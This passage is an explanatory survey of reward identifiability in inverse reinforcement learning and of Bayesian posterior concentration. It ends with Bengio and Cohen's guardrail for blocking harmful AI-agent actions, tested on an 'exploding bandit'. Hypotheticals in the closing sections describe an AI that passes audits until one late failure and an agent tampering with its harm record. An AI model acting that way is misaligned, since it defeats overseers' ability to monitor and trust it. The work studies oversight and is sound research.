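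A maximum-entropy demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by $1/\beta$. When valuing an action, this demonstrator accounts for their own later randomness, whereas a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator assumes their later choices will be optimal. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a known $\beta$, the same changes to the reward leave the behaviour of both kinds of demonstrator unchanged.

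| Change to the reward | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrator, known $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Same behaviour | Different behaviour |
| Potential shaping | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Redistribution over next states | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Any other change that keeps the same actions optimal | Same behaviour | Different behaviour |

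Cao and colleagues give a formula for everything that a maximum-entropy demonstrator leaves open. They write the reward as $f(s,a)$, averaged over next states, which hides redistribution. The person's policy satisfies $\log\pi(a\mid s)=\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))$, where $Q(s,a)=f(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ and both values include the bonus for randomness. Solving for the reward gives

$$f(s,a)=\tfrac1\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

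with $v=V$. They proved that any other function $v$ works too, because the resulting reward leads to the same policy and has $v$ as its value function. To see why, let $g$ be $\beta$ times the gap between the reward's true value function and $v$. Substituting the formula shows that $e^{g(s)}$ is an average, over the person's actions, of $e$ raised to $\gamma$ times the expected $g$ at the next state. In the state where $g$ is smallest, this gives $\min g\ge\gamma\min g$, so $\min g\ge0$ because $\gamma<1$. In the state where $g$ is largest, it gives $\max g\le0$. So $g$ is zero everywhere.

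In an environment with 100 states and four actions, $f$ consists of 400 numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy gives only 300 independent numbers. The other 100, one for each state, remain undetermined however long the observer watches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this type of result beyond finite sets of states and actions, where the demonstrator's behaviour still determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes on events that never happen.

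One option is to adopt a normalisation, a rule that picks one reward from each set of equivalent ones, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. The simplest rule is to set $v=0$, which makes the reward $\frac1\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The estimation problem then has a single answer, but that answer is partly a convention, and it exists whether or not the person is a maximum-entropy agent. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, any policy that gives every action some probability has a maximum-entropy explanation, and the reward in that explanation need not be the person's own. So an observer who watches only one environment and places no limits on the reward cannot learn from such behaviour that the model of the demonstrator is wrong.

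### A bus that stops at B or C

Suppose that a person at a junction can stay there, for a reward of 0.8, or take a bus that is equally likely to go to B or C. Reward function 1 gives 2 for reaching B and 0 for C, while reward function 2 gives 0 for B and 2 for C. The bus has an expected reward of 1 under either function, so a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ takes it with probability $\sigma(1-0.8)$, or about 55%.

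A Bayesian observer sees a record $D$ of choices $a_1,\dots,a_n$ at the junction. The probability of the record also includes a factor of one half for each bus ride, but that factor comes from the bus and is the same under both rewards, so it cancels. The posterior ratio is then

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid D)}{P(R_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{R_1}(a_i)}{\pi_{R_2}(a_i)}=\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)},$$

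because each term in the product is either $0.55/0.55$ or $0.45/0.45$. If the observer starts with odds of 3:1 for reward 1, they stay at 3:1 however many demonstrations follow. The observer does learn something from the record if other rewards were also possible at the start. The evidence narrows the candidates down to those under which the payments for B and C average 1. Within that group, the prior alone decides.

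The system then gets a choice that the person never had, between a door to B and a door to C. With 3:1 odds, the door to B has an expected reward of 1.5 and the door to C has 0.5, so the system goes to B. There is a 25% chance that it gets a reward of 0 when it could have had 2, and more demonstrations do not reduce that chance. The data also gives no guidance to a learner that fits a single reward function, so its choice will depend on its starting point or on some built-in preference of the training method.

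A preference for simple rewards doesn't settle this case. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors for sparse or low-rank rewards to choose among the many that fit the demonstrations. A sparse reward has few non-zero entries. A sparsity prior would count against a reward that gives 1 at each stop, but it couldn't choose between rewards 1 and 2, which are equally sparse.

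Assuming that rewards depend only on the state doesn't help either. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour fixes a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only $\Phi$ for which $\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a]$ is the same for every action $a$. In the bus example, let $\Phi$ be 2 at B, −2 at C and 0 everywhere else. At the junction, the expression is 0 both for staying and for taking the bus, because the 2 and the −2 average to 0. At B and C there is no choice to make. This $\Phi$ isn't constant, so behaviour in this environment doesn't fix a state-only reward up to a constant.

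### The same task and a new one

Ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data would lead the system to do the same thing. Skalse and colleagues formalize this condition by letting $f(R)$ be the data that a person with reward $R$ would produce in the limit, and $g(R)$ be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The data suffice if $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1)=g(R_2)$.

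If the system will work at the same junction with the same bus, the condition holds. Both rewards make the bus worth 1, which is more than 0.8, so the system correctly takes the bus. Potential shaping and redistribution never change which policies are optimal as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. A developer who only wants to imitate the person doesn't need the reward, since the policy is known.

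However, the guarantee covers only fully optimal policies. With an optimal demonstrator, a mistake's reward could be slightly or catastrophically lower than the best action's, and the data would be the same. This doesn't matter for a system that never makes the mistake, but a system whose training stopped early probably will make it. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just the best ones.

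The ambiguity can become unlimited in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that, whatever the true reward and transition probabilities, redistribution in the training environment can produce any expected rewards in the new one for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ. Suppose the bus now stops at B 51% of the time instead of 50%. A reward that pays −549 at B and 551 at C averages 1 in the old environment, so it fits the person's choices perfectly. In the new environment, the bus has an expected reward of −10.

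This example depends on extreme rewards. If every reward has to lie between 0 and 2, the bus is worth between 0.98 and 1.02 in the new environment, so the one-point shift hardly matters. But opening two doors is as large a shift as possible, and the value of going to B can then be anything from 0 to 2. A developer who can justify a bound on rewards therefore gets some protection against small changes in the environment, but not against new options. An AI system that can do things the demonstrator couldn't is in a new environment in this sense, even if it works in the same room.

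Changing the discount factor also counts as changing the environment. In the hallway example, potential shaping had no effect because the extra 5 for entering canceled the later loss of 10, which was discounted by half. A system that uses the same reward but plans with $\gamma=0.9$ values that loss at 9, so the hallway looks 4 worse than it is and the system avoids it.

Human discounting often doesn't fit any fixed $\gamma$. Experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away has weight $1/(1+kt)$ for some $k>0$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied such demonstrators in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. In nearly all such tasks, if the system and the person give the next step different relative weights, some reward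 fits the person's behaviour perfectly but leads the system to a different policy than the true reward would. This is a problem for systems meant to learn what people want and then pursue it more patiently than they do.

### Varied environments and what they cost

Cao and colleagues showed that a second environment can remove almost all of the ambiguity. Suppose an observer knows the maximum-entropy policies for two environments with different discount factors or transition probabilities, and assumes that both come from the same reward. For each environment, their formula gives the reward in terms of one unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives a linear equation for every state and action, so there are usually many more equations than unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations either determine the reward up to a constant or have no solution, in which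 case no single reward explains both policies.

"Enough" has a precise meaning here. The two environments must be value-distinguishing, which means that the equation

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for all states and actions only if at least one of $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. The tilde marks the second environment.

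Two discount factors don't satisfy this condition in the bus example. Let $w$ and $\tilde w$ both be 2 at B, −2 at C and 0 elsewhere. At the junction, both sides are zero whatever the discount factors are, because the 2 and the −2 average to zero. Watching both a patient person and an impatient one take this bus would still not show which stop they like.

Changing the route does distinguish the two rewards. If a second bus goes to B 70% of the time, it is worth 1.4 under reward 1 and 0.6 under reward 2. The person then takes it 64.6% of the time under reward 1 and 45.0% under reward 2, and by the normal approximation about 70 observed choices are enough to tell the rewards apart with an error probability of at most 5%. If the second bus goes to B 51% of the time, the theorem still applies, but the two shares are 55.5% and 54.5%, and the observer needs about 27,000 choices for the same accuracy.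 Cao and colleagues warn more generally that when environments barely differ, solving for the reward turns small errors in the estimated policies into large errors in the reward.

They also found that a deadline can replace the second environment. If the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows the terminal reward, the person's policies with ten steps left and with two steps left provide different evidence about the same reward. This works only if different plans lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. It fails for the original bus example because every plan gives equal expected time in B and C.

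Amin and Singh considered an experimenter who can choose the transition probabilities freely and watch an optimal agent respond. They first separated the ambiguity that experiments could remove from the ambiguity that they couldn't. Adding a constant or changing the units makes no difference to an optimal agent in any of their environments, so nothing is lost by setting the worst state to 0 and the best to 1. Their algorithm then works as follows:

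1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or swap to the partner state. Its choice shows which of the two it likes at least as well. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there for sure and a gamble between the worst and the best state. Adjust the odds of the gamble by binary search until the agent is nearly indifferent.

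One experiment can test all the pairs, or all the gambles, at once. With 1,024 states, finding the best state takes ten experiments, finding the worst takes another ten, and seven more determine every reward to within 1% of the full range. The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

This approach requires someone to rebuild the world for each experiment, which Amin and Singh themselves call unrealistic, so they also studied an experimenter who can only pick from a fixed set of environments. In their simulations, an agent moves through a 10-by-10 grid where one state has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none, and the experimenter can only place walls. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some state's reward by more than 5. Blocking routes helps because it forces the agent to trade off reward against distance.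 If an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 prefers a spot four steps away to a better one 11 steps away, the nearer spot's reward must be at least $0.8^7$, or 21%, of the other's.

All of these repairs also assume that the reward stays the same while the environment changes. For people, that is plausible when a commuter takes a new bus route, but much less so when someone moves to another country or gets a new kind of job. An observer would learn the most from these larger changes.

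It may not be necessary to identify the reward fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that watching someone in several environments guarantees transfer when the transition matrices are linearly independent, even if the reward isn't fully identified. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) covers games in which one player responds to another's strategy. When a single pair of strategies can't determine the exact reward, its goal is a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses.

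An observer can also ask someone to compare options directly. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons between short pieces of behaviour, with Boltzmann noise and unlimited data, determine the reward everywhere except on impossible transitions. If someone with $\beta=1$ chooses between arriving at B and arriving at C, they pick B 88% of the time under reward 1 and 12% under reward 2. A single answer therefore shifts the odds between the two rewards by a factor of 7.4, whereas watching a billion bus rides didn't shift them at all. But Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the form of the noise. If the person always picked the better option, their answers would only rank the outcomes. For example, the observer could learn that they prefer B to staying and staying to C, but not whether they prefer a half chance of each stop to staying.

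### When the person's mistakes are unknown too

So far the observer has known how the person turns a reward into behaviour. An example from Skalse and Abate shows how much this assumption matters. A person can buy a gym membership, for a reward of $-1$, or go home. At the gym, the person can go home or exercise, which gives a reward of $-16$ and then a reward of $30$ one step later. The person discounts hyperbolically with $k=1$. At the start, the full plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$, so joining looks worthwhile. At the gym, the rest of the plan is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so the person goes home. Someone who doesn't foresee this change of mind buys a membership and never uses it.

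Another person might buy the same membership because they like owning it, and stay away because they hate exercise and get little out of it. They have a different reward and make no mistakes, but they behave exactly as the first person does. A helpful system should encourage the first person to exercise and leave the second alone.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) studied the general form of this problem in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe behaviour with a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ exactly and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$. Without restrictions on the planner, every reward is part of some such pair, because a planner can return $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

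An obvious response is to prefer simple explanations, and Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any program for a compatible pair can be turned into a program for the policy with a short addition, which applies the planner to the reward. From the policy, a few more lines produce these three pairs:

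- a planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Each of these absurd explanations is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair. They describe a person who wants nothing, one who wants exactly what they do, and one who always does the opposite of what they want.

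Realistic accounts of a person are probably longer, because they have to specify the person's biases in detail. Mindermann and Armstrong mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A realistic planner would have to state how strong this effect is for each kind of product. Such accounts also depend on judgements that vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions in a survey. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit of program length, an account 100 bits longer starts out about $10^{30}$ times less likely. All the pairs predict the same behaviour, so more demonstrations never change this ratio, just as the odds stayed at 3:1 in the bus example.

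The paper acknowledges two weaknesses in this result. First, program length depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently odd language the true account of a person could be the shortest program. The proofs therefore assume a reasonable language, in which the steps above take little code, but "reasonable" has no settled definition. Second, the claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, which the paper supports with qualitative arguments.

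A second argument doesn't rely on the conjecture. If the correct reward is negated, and the correct planner is changed to negate the reward it receives before planning, the two negations cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The new pair is only a few instructions longer than the correct one, so simplicity can't reliably separate what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Varying the environment doesn't remove this ambiguity. If Amin and Singh's algorithm tested someone who always picks the worse option, every comparison would be reversed, and the algorithm would return 0 for the best state and 1 for the worst. It would estimate these reversed rewards as precisely as usual, after the usual number of experiments.

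Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes what he calls the easy goal inference problem in a post on the Alignment Forum. The solver has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano considers even this version wide open.

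Christiano argues in part that predictive accuracy can't guide the choice of a model of human error, because models that disagree about what counts as a mistake can predict the same behaviour. A developer can test a model of behaviour by checking its predictions, but a perfect one will reproduce the person's decisions, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a system needs to know which parts of the behaviour to drop, and Christiano says this makes the error model the central part of the method.

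Asking the person what they want doesn't fully solve the problem, because answers are behaviour too. Christiano's table already includes everything the person would say in any conversation. To learn from someone's answers, an observer has to assume something about how those answers relate to what the person wants, for example that people usually tell the truth about simple preferences. This mild assumption would be enough to rule out the sign-flipped account. It helps much less with the gym member, who may sincerely say "I want to exercise" at home and "I want to leave" at the gym.

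### Assumptions from outside the data

Mindermann and Armstrong think it may still be possible to infer preferences. People routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Since the impossibility result applies to people as well, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, would be sufficient. This is reasonable, but a convergence theorem for such a method could show only that it converges to what the person wants according to the assumptions, and no amount of behaviour could reveal that the assumptions were wrong.

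Researchers can also learn the link between reward and behaviour from cases where they already know the reward, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does. In an experiment that pays participants for points, for example, researchers know what the participants are trying to achieve, so they can observe mistakes directly. They still have to assume that people make similar mistakes when pursuing goals that nobody assigned them, such as health or a good career.

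Modelling a bias that psychologists have already described can improve inferences about reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites work by Chan and colleagues in which modelling structured irrationality led to better inferences than assuming perfect rationality. This fits the result for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, whose errors reveal the scale of their rewards. In both cases, the benefit depends on modelling the errors correctly.

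The last reply is to limit the task. Christiano accepts that inferring goals works in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Drivers, passengers and developers agree that drifting out of a lane is a mistake, so the normative assumptions are easy to write down. He doubts that the method can work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, where people disagree about which past decisions were mistakes.

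## When a Bayesian learner's beliefs settle on the truth

The odds between the two bus rewards stayed at 3:1 because both rewards predicted the same choices. When a Bayesian learner's hypotheses instead predict different data and one of them is true, its probability for the true hypothesis goes to one as observations accumulate. Two recent proposals for supervising AI systems rely on this form of posterior concentration.

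### Why the odds grow

The simplest theorem concerns a finite or countably infinite list of hypotheses, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each hypothesis is a different probability distribution over single observations. The data are independent draws from one of these distributions, $h^*$, and the prior gives $h^*$ a positive probability. Then the posterior probability of $h^*$ converges to 1 with probability one.

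Most of the proof follows from Bayes' rule. After $n$ observations $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the log odds for the truth against a rival $h$ are

$$\ln\frac{P(h^*)}{P(h)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{h^*(z_i)}{h(z_i)}.$$

The average of each term in the sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $h$ from $h^*$, in nats. It is positive whenever the distributions differ. Since $\ln x\le x-1$, the average of $\ln(h/h^*)$ is at most the average of $h/h^*-1$, which is at most zero, and equality requires $h=h^*$. By the law of large numbers, the log odds therefore grow in proportion to $n$, and the rival's share of the probability shrinks to zero.

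That settles the matter for a finite list of hypotheses. With infinitely many rivals, the probability of each one still shrinks toward zero, but at any given time infinitely many have hardly begun to shrink, and their combined probability might stay large. Joseph Doob solved this problem in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives his argument in full. The argument assumes that the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior. On average, the next observation then leaves the learner's probability for any given hypothesis unchanged. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and a bounded martingale must converge. Here the limit is the probability of the hypothesis given the entire infinite record. The frequency of every outcome can be read from that record, and those frequencies identify the true hypothesis, so the limit is 1 for the truth and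 0 for everything else.

So far, the result holds with probability one when the truth is drawn from the prior. If it failed with probability $q>0$ when the truth is $h^*$, the overall probability of failure would be at least $P(h^*)\,q$. This is positive, which contradicts the result, so $q=0$.

### When each hypothesis has prior probability zero

This last step fails if there are uncountably many hypotheses. Suppose the share of raters who prefer an answer could be any number between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. Each exact value then has prior probability zero, so $P(h^*)\,q$ is zero whatever $q$ is. Doob's theorem still guarantees convergence outside a set of values with prior probability zero, but the true share could be in that set. Miller answers critics by pointing out that a sensible prior over finitely many unknown numbers keeps the set very small, though he grants that the theorem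 can't show whether a particular value is in it.

If a learner starts with a uniform prior over the share of raters who would pick an answer, and $m$ of $n$ raters pick it, the posterior mean is $(m+1)/(n+2)$. This converges to the true share as $n$ grows, whatever that share is. In richer models, a learner's beliefs can fail to converge to the truth even when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth.

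Suppose a supervisor sorts an AI system's failures into kinds numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and kind $k$ makes up a share $2^{-k}$ of them. Hypothesis $H_m$ has the correct shares for kinds 2 to $m$, adds the remainder to kind 1, and rules out every kind above $m$. It misplaces a share of only $2^{-m}$, so these hypotheses get arbitrarily close to the truth as $m$ grows. Another hypothesis, $G$, gives kind $k$ a share of $\tfrac14(\tfrac34)^{k-1}$. This is badly wrong, since it puts kind 1 at 25% of failures when the true figure is 50%. The prior probability of $H_m$ is $e^{-4^m}$, and $G$ gets the rest.

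After 1,000 failures, there is a 98% chance that the supervisor has seen one of kind 9 or higher. That refutes $H_1$ to $H_8$, and the surviving hypotheses started with a combined prior of about $e^{-262{,}144}$. The 1,000 failures favour the best survivors over $G$ by only about 290 nats, so $G$ has almost all the probability. More data doesn't help, because the highest kind seen so far grows roughly as $\log_2 n$, so the prior penalty on the survivors grows as $n^2$ while the evidence for them grows only as $n$.

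The prior in this example is contrived, but such failures are common in a topological sense. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, recounts that the statistician David Freedman found a counterexample in 1963 and then showed that, in rich models, the pairs of truth and prior for which the posterior concentrates on the truth form a meagre set. The pairs for which it fails to do so therefore form a residual set, the kind that contains "almost all" points in Belot's argument. In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman found more natural examples, in which the learner only has to estimate the centre of an unknown distribution.

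Lorraine Schwartz had already published a condition on the prior in 1965 that rules out such failures. For every $\delta>0$, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is below $\delta$. There must also be statistical tests that distinguish the truth from all hypotheses outside a chosen neighbourhood, with error rates that go to zero. This works because the log-likelihood of hypotheses near the truth falls behind that of the truth by at most about $\delta$ nats per observation, while the tests imply that distant hypotheses fall behind at some fixed rate. Because $\delta$ can be chosen below that rate, the posterior probability of the distant hypotheses goes to zero. In the example above, every $H_m$ gives zero probability to something that happens, so its divergence from the truth is infinite and the condition fails.

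*Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes Schwartz's theorem as an improvement on Doob's because it holds at every point that meets the condition. The condition isn't necessary, though. Kleijn gives the example of observations that fall in an interval of known width and unknown position. Any error in the position makes the divergence infinite, but the posterior still concentrates on the true position.

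The two AI proposals below avoid most of these difficulties by using countable lists of hypotheses.

### How many labels it takes

The KL divergence also gives the speed of concentration. Suppose a learner is deciding whether 52% or 48% of raters agree with a certain answer, and 52% is the truth. Each label is worth on average

$$0.52\ln\frac{0.52}{0.48}+0.48\ln\frac{0.48}{0.52}=0.0032\text{ nats}.$$

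If the learner starts with odds of 1:1000 against the truth and should end with 20:1 in favour, the odds have to grow by a factor of 20,000, or 9.9 nats. That takes about 3,100 labels on average. Each label moves the log odds up or down by 0.08, so their standard deviation after 3,100 labels is 4.4 nats. Only about half of learners will have reached 20:1 by then. For a 95% chance, the learner needs about 6,400 labels.

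The calculation assumes that every label bears on the question. If the two hypotheses differ only in a situation that arises in one prompt out of a million, the average information per prompt is a million times smaller, and the same shift takes about 3.1 billion prompts. Making the difference between the hypotheses dramatic doesn't remove this problem:

| What the hypotheses predict | How often the situation arises | Average observations needed to go from 1:1000 to 20:1 |
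|---|---|---|
| 73% or 50% agreement | Every prompt | 90 |
| 52% or 48% agreement | Every prompt | 3,100 |
| 99% or 1% agreement | One prompt in a million | 2.2 million |
| 52% or 48% agreement | One prompt in a million | 3.1 billion |

A developer who buys 100,000 labels has a 90% chance of seeing no prompt of the rare type. In that case, the odds are still the prior odds, even though the theorem applies.

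A prior that favours short descriptions also increases the amount of data needed. In Mindermann and Armstrong's problem, no amount of data could offset a 100-bit handicap, because all the accounts predicted the same behaviour. When the predictions do differ, a finite amount of data can offset it. If each label provides 0.0032 nats, offsetting 100 bits (69 nats) takes about 21,600 labels.

### A limit on the total error

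A learner can also predict the next observation by averaging the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The probability it gives to a whole record is then $M(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\sum_j P(h_j)\,h_j(z_1,\dots,z_n)$. One term in this sum belongs to the truth, so $M$ is at least $P(h^*)$ times the true probability of the record. Dividing, taking logarithms and averaging over records gives

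$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb E\big[\text{KL divergence of the prediction at step }t\text{ from the truth}\big]\le\ln\frac{1}{P(h^*)}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $n$, so the expected total error stays finite however long the learner goes on. The argument doesn't assume that observations are independent, so a hypothesis can describe a whole sequence in which the past affects the future. If the learner initially gives the truth odds of 1:1000, the total is at most 6.9 nats. When the outcome is yes or no, a prediction that is off by $d$ adds at least $2d^2$ nats to the total. On average, the learner therefore makes at most 345 predictions that are off by ten percentage points or more, and fewer than 14 that are off by 50 or more.

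Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proved a bound of this type for a learner whose hypotheses are all computer programs, with a prior that roughly halves for each extra bit of program length. The truth only has to be computable. If the shortest program for the truth has a million bits (125 kilobytes), the total is at most about 693,000 nats, which allows about 35 million errors of ten percentage points. No computer could run this learner exactly, because the sum over all programs isn't computable.

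A bound on a Bayesian learner's total prediction error doesn't limit how late the errors can occur. Suppose a Bayesian supervisor considers two hypotheses about an AI system. One is that it will pass every audit, and the other is that it will pass every audit except the ten-billionth. The second is true but starts with odds of 1:1000. The two hypotheses make the same predictions for the first 9,999,999,999 audits, so the odds don't change. At the next audit, the supervisor gives failure a probability of about 0.1%, and its log loss when the system fails is $\ln 1001 \approx 6.9$ nats. This single loss equals the bound on the supervisor's total loss.

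The bound also covers only predictions about observations the learner goes on to make. A supervisor who blocks an action never sees what would have happened, so errors about blocked actions don't count towards the total.

### A guardrail that doubts its best hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use posterior concentration to decide whether an AI agent may take an action. Each hypothesis describes how the world works and gives a probability that the action will cause harm, where harm is a yes-or-no event. A guardrail blocks the action if its estimate of that probability exceeds a threshold $C$.

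The paper compares the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, a majority vote can approve a disastrous action. Following the most pessimistic member is always safe, but if some members hold far-fetched theories, the committee may approve nothing. The guardrail therefore has to weigh how pessimistic a hypothesis is against how plausible it is.

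When the data are independent draws, the paper picks the hypothesis $\tilde h$ that maximises posterior probability times predicted harm, and uses $\tilde h$'s harm probability as the estimate. By the concentration theorem, there is some number $N$ of observations after which the truth is always the most probable hypothesis. From then on, writing $f(h)$ for the harm that $h$ predicts,

$$P(h^*\mid D)f(\tilde h)\ge P(\tilde h\mid D)f(\tilde h)\ge P(h^*\mid D)f(h^*).$$

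The left inequality holds because the truth is the most probable hypothesis, and the right one because $\tilde h$ maximises the product. Dividing by $P(h^*\mid D)$ shows that the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

Before $N$, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior probability of 10% and predicts harm with probability 90%, while a rival has a posterior probability of 90% and predicts harm with probability 20%. The products are 0.09 and 0.18, so the guardrail uses the rival's figure of 20%. Nobody can calculate $N$ in advance, because it depends on which hypothesis is true and on which data happen to be sampled. In the case of 52% against 48%, if the odds start at 1:1000 against the truth, they become even after about 2,200 labels on average, and the truth can still fall behind after that. If only one prompt in a million is relevant,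 reaching even odds takes about 2.2 billion prompts.

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data aren't independent draws, and its posterior need not concentrate on the truth. The paper gives an example with two hypotheses about a sequence of zeros and ones. The true hypothesis says the first observation is 1 with probability $\delta$, the other says it is certain to be 1, and both predict fair coin flips after that. If $\delta$ is 5%, the prior is even and the first observation is 1, the probability of the true hypothesis drops to 4.8% and stays there.

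The paper's replacement result shows that the learner can't do much worse than this. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the truth never falls below $\delta$ times its prior probability. The proof tracks $W_t$, which is one divided by the posterior probability of the truth after $t$ observations. If the next observation is $z$, then $W_t$ is multiplied by the ratio of the learner's probability for $z$ to the true probability of $z$. Averaged over the true probabilities, this ratio is at most one, because the true probabilities cancel and the learner's sum to at most one. So $W_t$ doesn't increase on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity of this kind ever reaches a level $\lambda$ is at most its starting value divided by $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=1/(\delta P(h^*))$ gives the result. Bengio and colleagues compare $W_t$ to the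 price of a stock that nobody can expect to make money by holding.

This version has no unknown $N$, so it applies from the system's first day. If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.1% and $\delta$ is 5%, then with 95% probability its posterior probability never falls below 0.005%. In that case, a guardrail that takes the worst prediction among all sufficiently plausible hypotheses will include the truth. In the paper, a hypothesis is sufficiently plausible if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all more probable hypotheses, where $\alpha$ is below $\delta P(h^*)$.

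This guarantee can make the guardrail overcautious. With $\alpha$ just under 0.005%, a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.01% can be enough to block an action. Suppose the true hypothesis has the other 99.99% and gives the action a 0.1% chance of harm, but the far-fetched one predicts certain harm. The guardrail then estimates the chance of harm at 100%. A second bound in the paper, which divides by $\delta P(h^*)$, is usually worse. Here that means multiplying by 20,000, so a hypothesis with 1% probability that predicts a 1% chance of harm pushes the bound to 200%.

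To set $\alpha$, the developer also has to guess the truth's prior probability. If the truth takes a thousand bits to describe under a prior that favours short programs, $\alpha$ has to be below $0.05\times2^{-1000}$. A rival with the same prior then keeps its veto until the data favour the truth by 696 nats, which takes about 217,000 labels at 0.0032 nats each. Rivals that differ from the truth only about actions the guardrail blocks could keep their veto forever, because the learner never gets evidence against them.

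This caution is clearly useful when a record of harm can differ from the harm itself, for instance because an agent tampers with the record. One hypothesis might treat $H=1$ as "harm occurred" and another as "the record shows harm". While the record is accurate, the two predict the same data, so their relative odds don't change. Once the record becomes inaccurate, the data shift the odds toward the second hypothesis, which is wrong. But if $\alpha$ is small enough, both hypotheses are very likely to remain in the plausible set until the record first fails. If the correct hypothesis treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail could block the first attempt.

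### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small simulated game. At each step, an agent picks one of ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has ten features, randomly set to 0 or 1, which the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features that are 1, and the actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists and updates them after each reward.

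If a reward exceeds a threshold, set close to the best arm's expected average reward, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Otherwise, an episode ends after 25 steps or when the guardrail rejects every arm. The experiments covered 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared the two cautious guardrails with two others. One averages the harm probability over the posterior, and the other is given the true hidden list.

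The cheating guardrail almost eliminated deaths when the threshold $C$ was small, but not when it was 0.1, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion. Averaging over the posterior also led to no deaths at small $C$, but at larger $C$ the agent died often, and it generally earned less reward than with the cheating guardrail. The results for the plausible-set guardrail depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent had few deaths and little reward, even at larger $C$. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and the agent died often. The guardrail designed for independent data behaved much like the plausible-set guardrail with a low $\alpha$.

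At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the plausible-set guardrail did about as well as plain averaging, with more deaths and less reward in some settings and fewer deaths and more reward in others. This is weak support for the method because the game is very favourable to it. The true hypothesis is one of only 1,024 under consideration, and the computer can calculate the posterior exactly.

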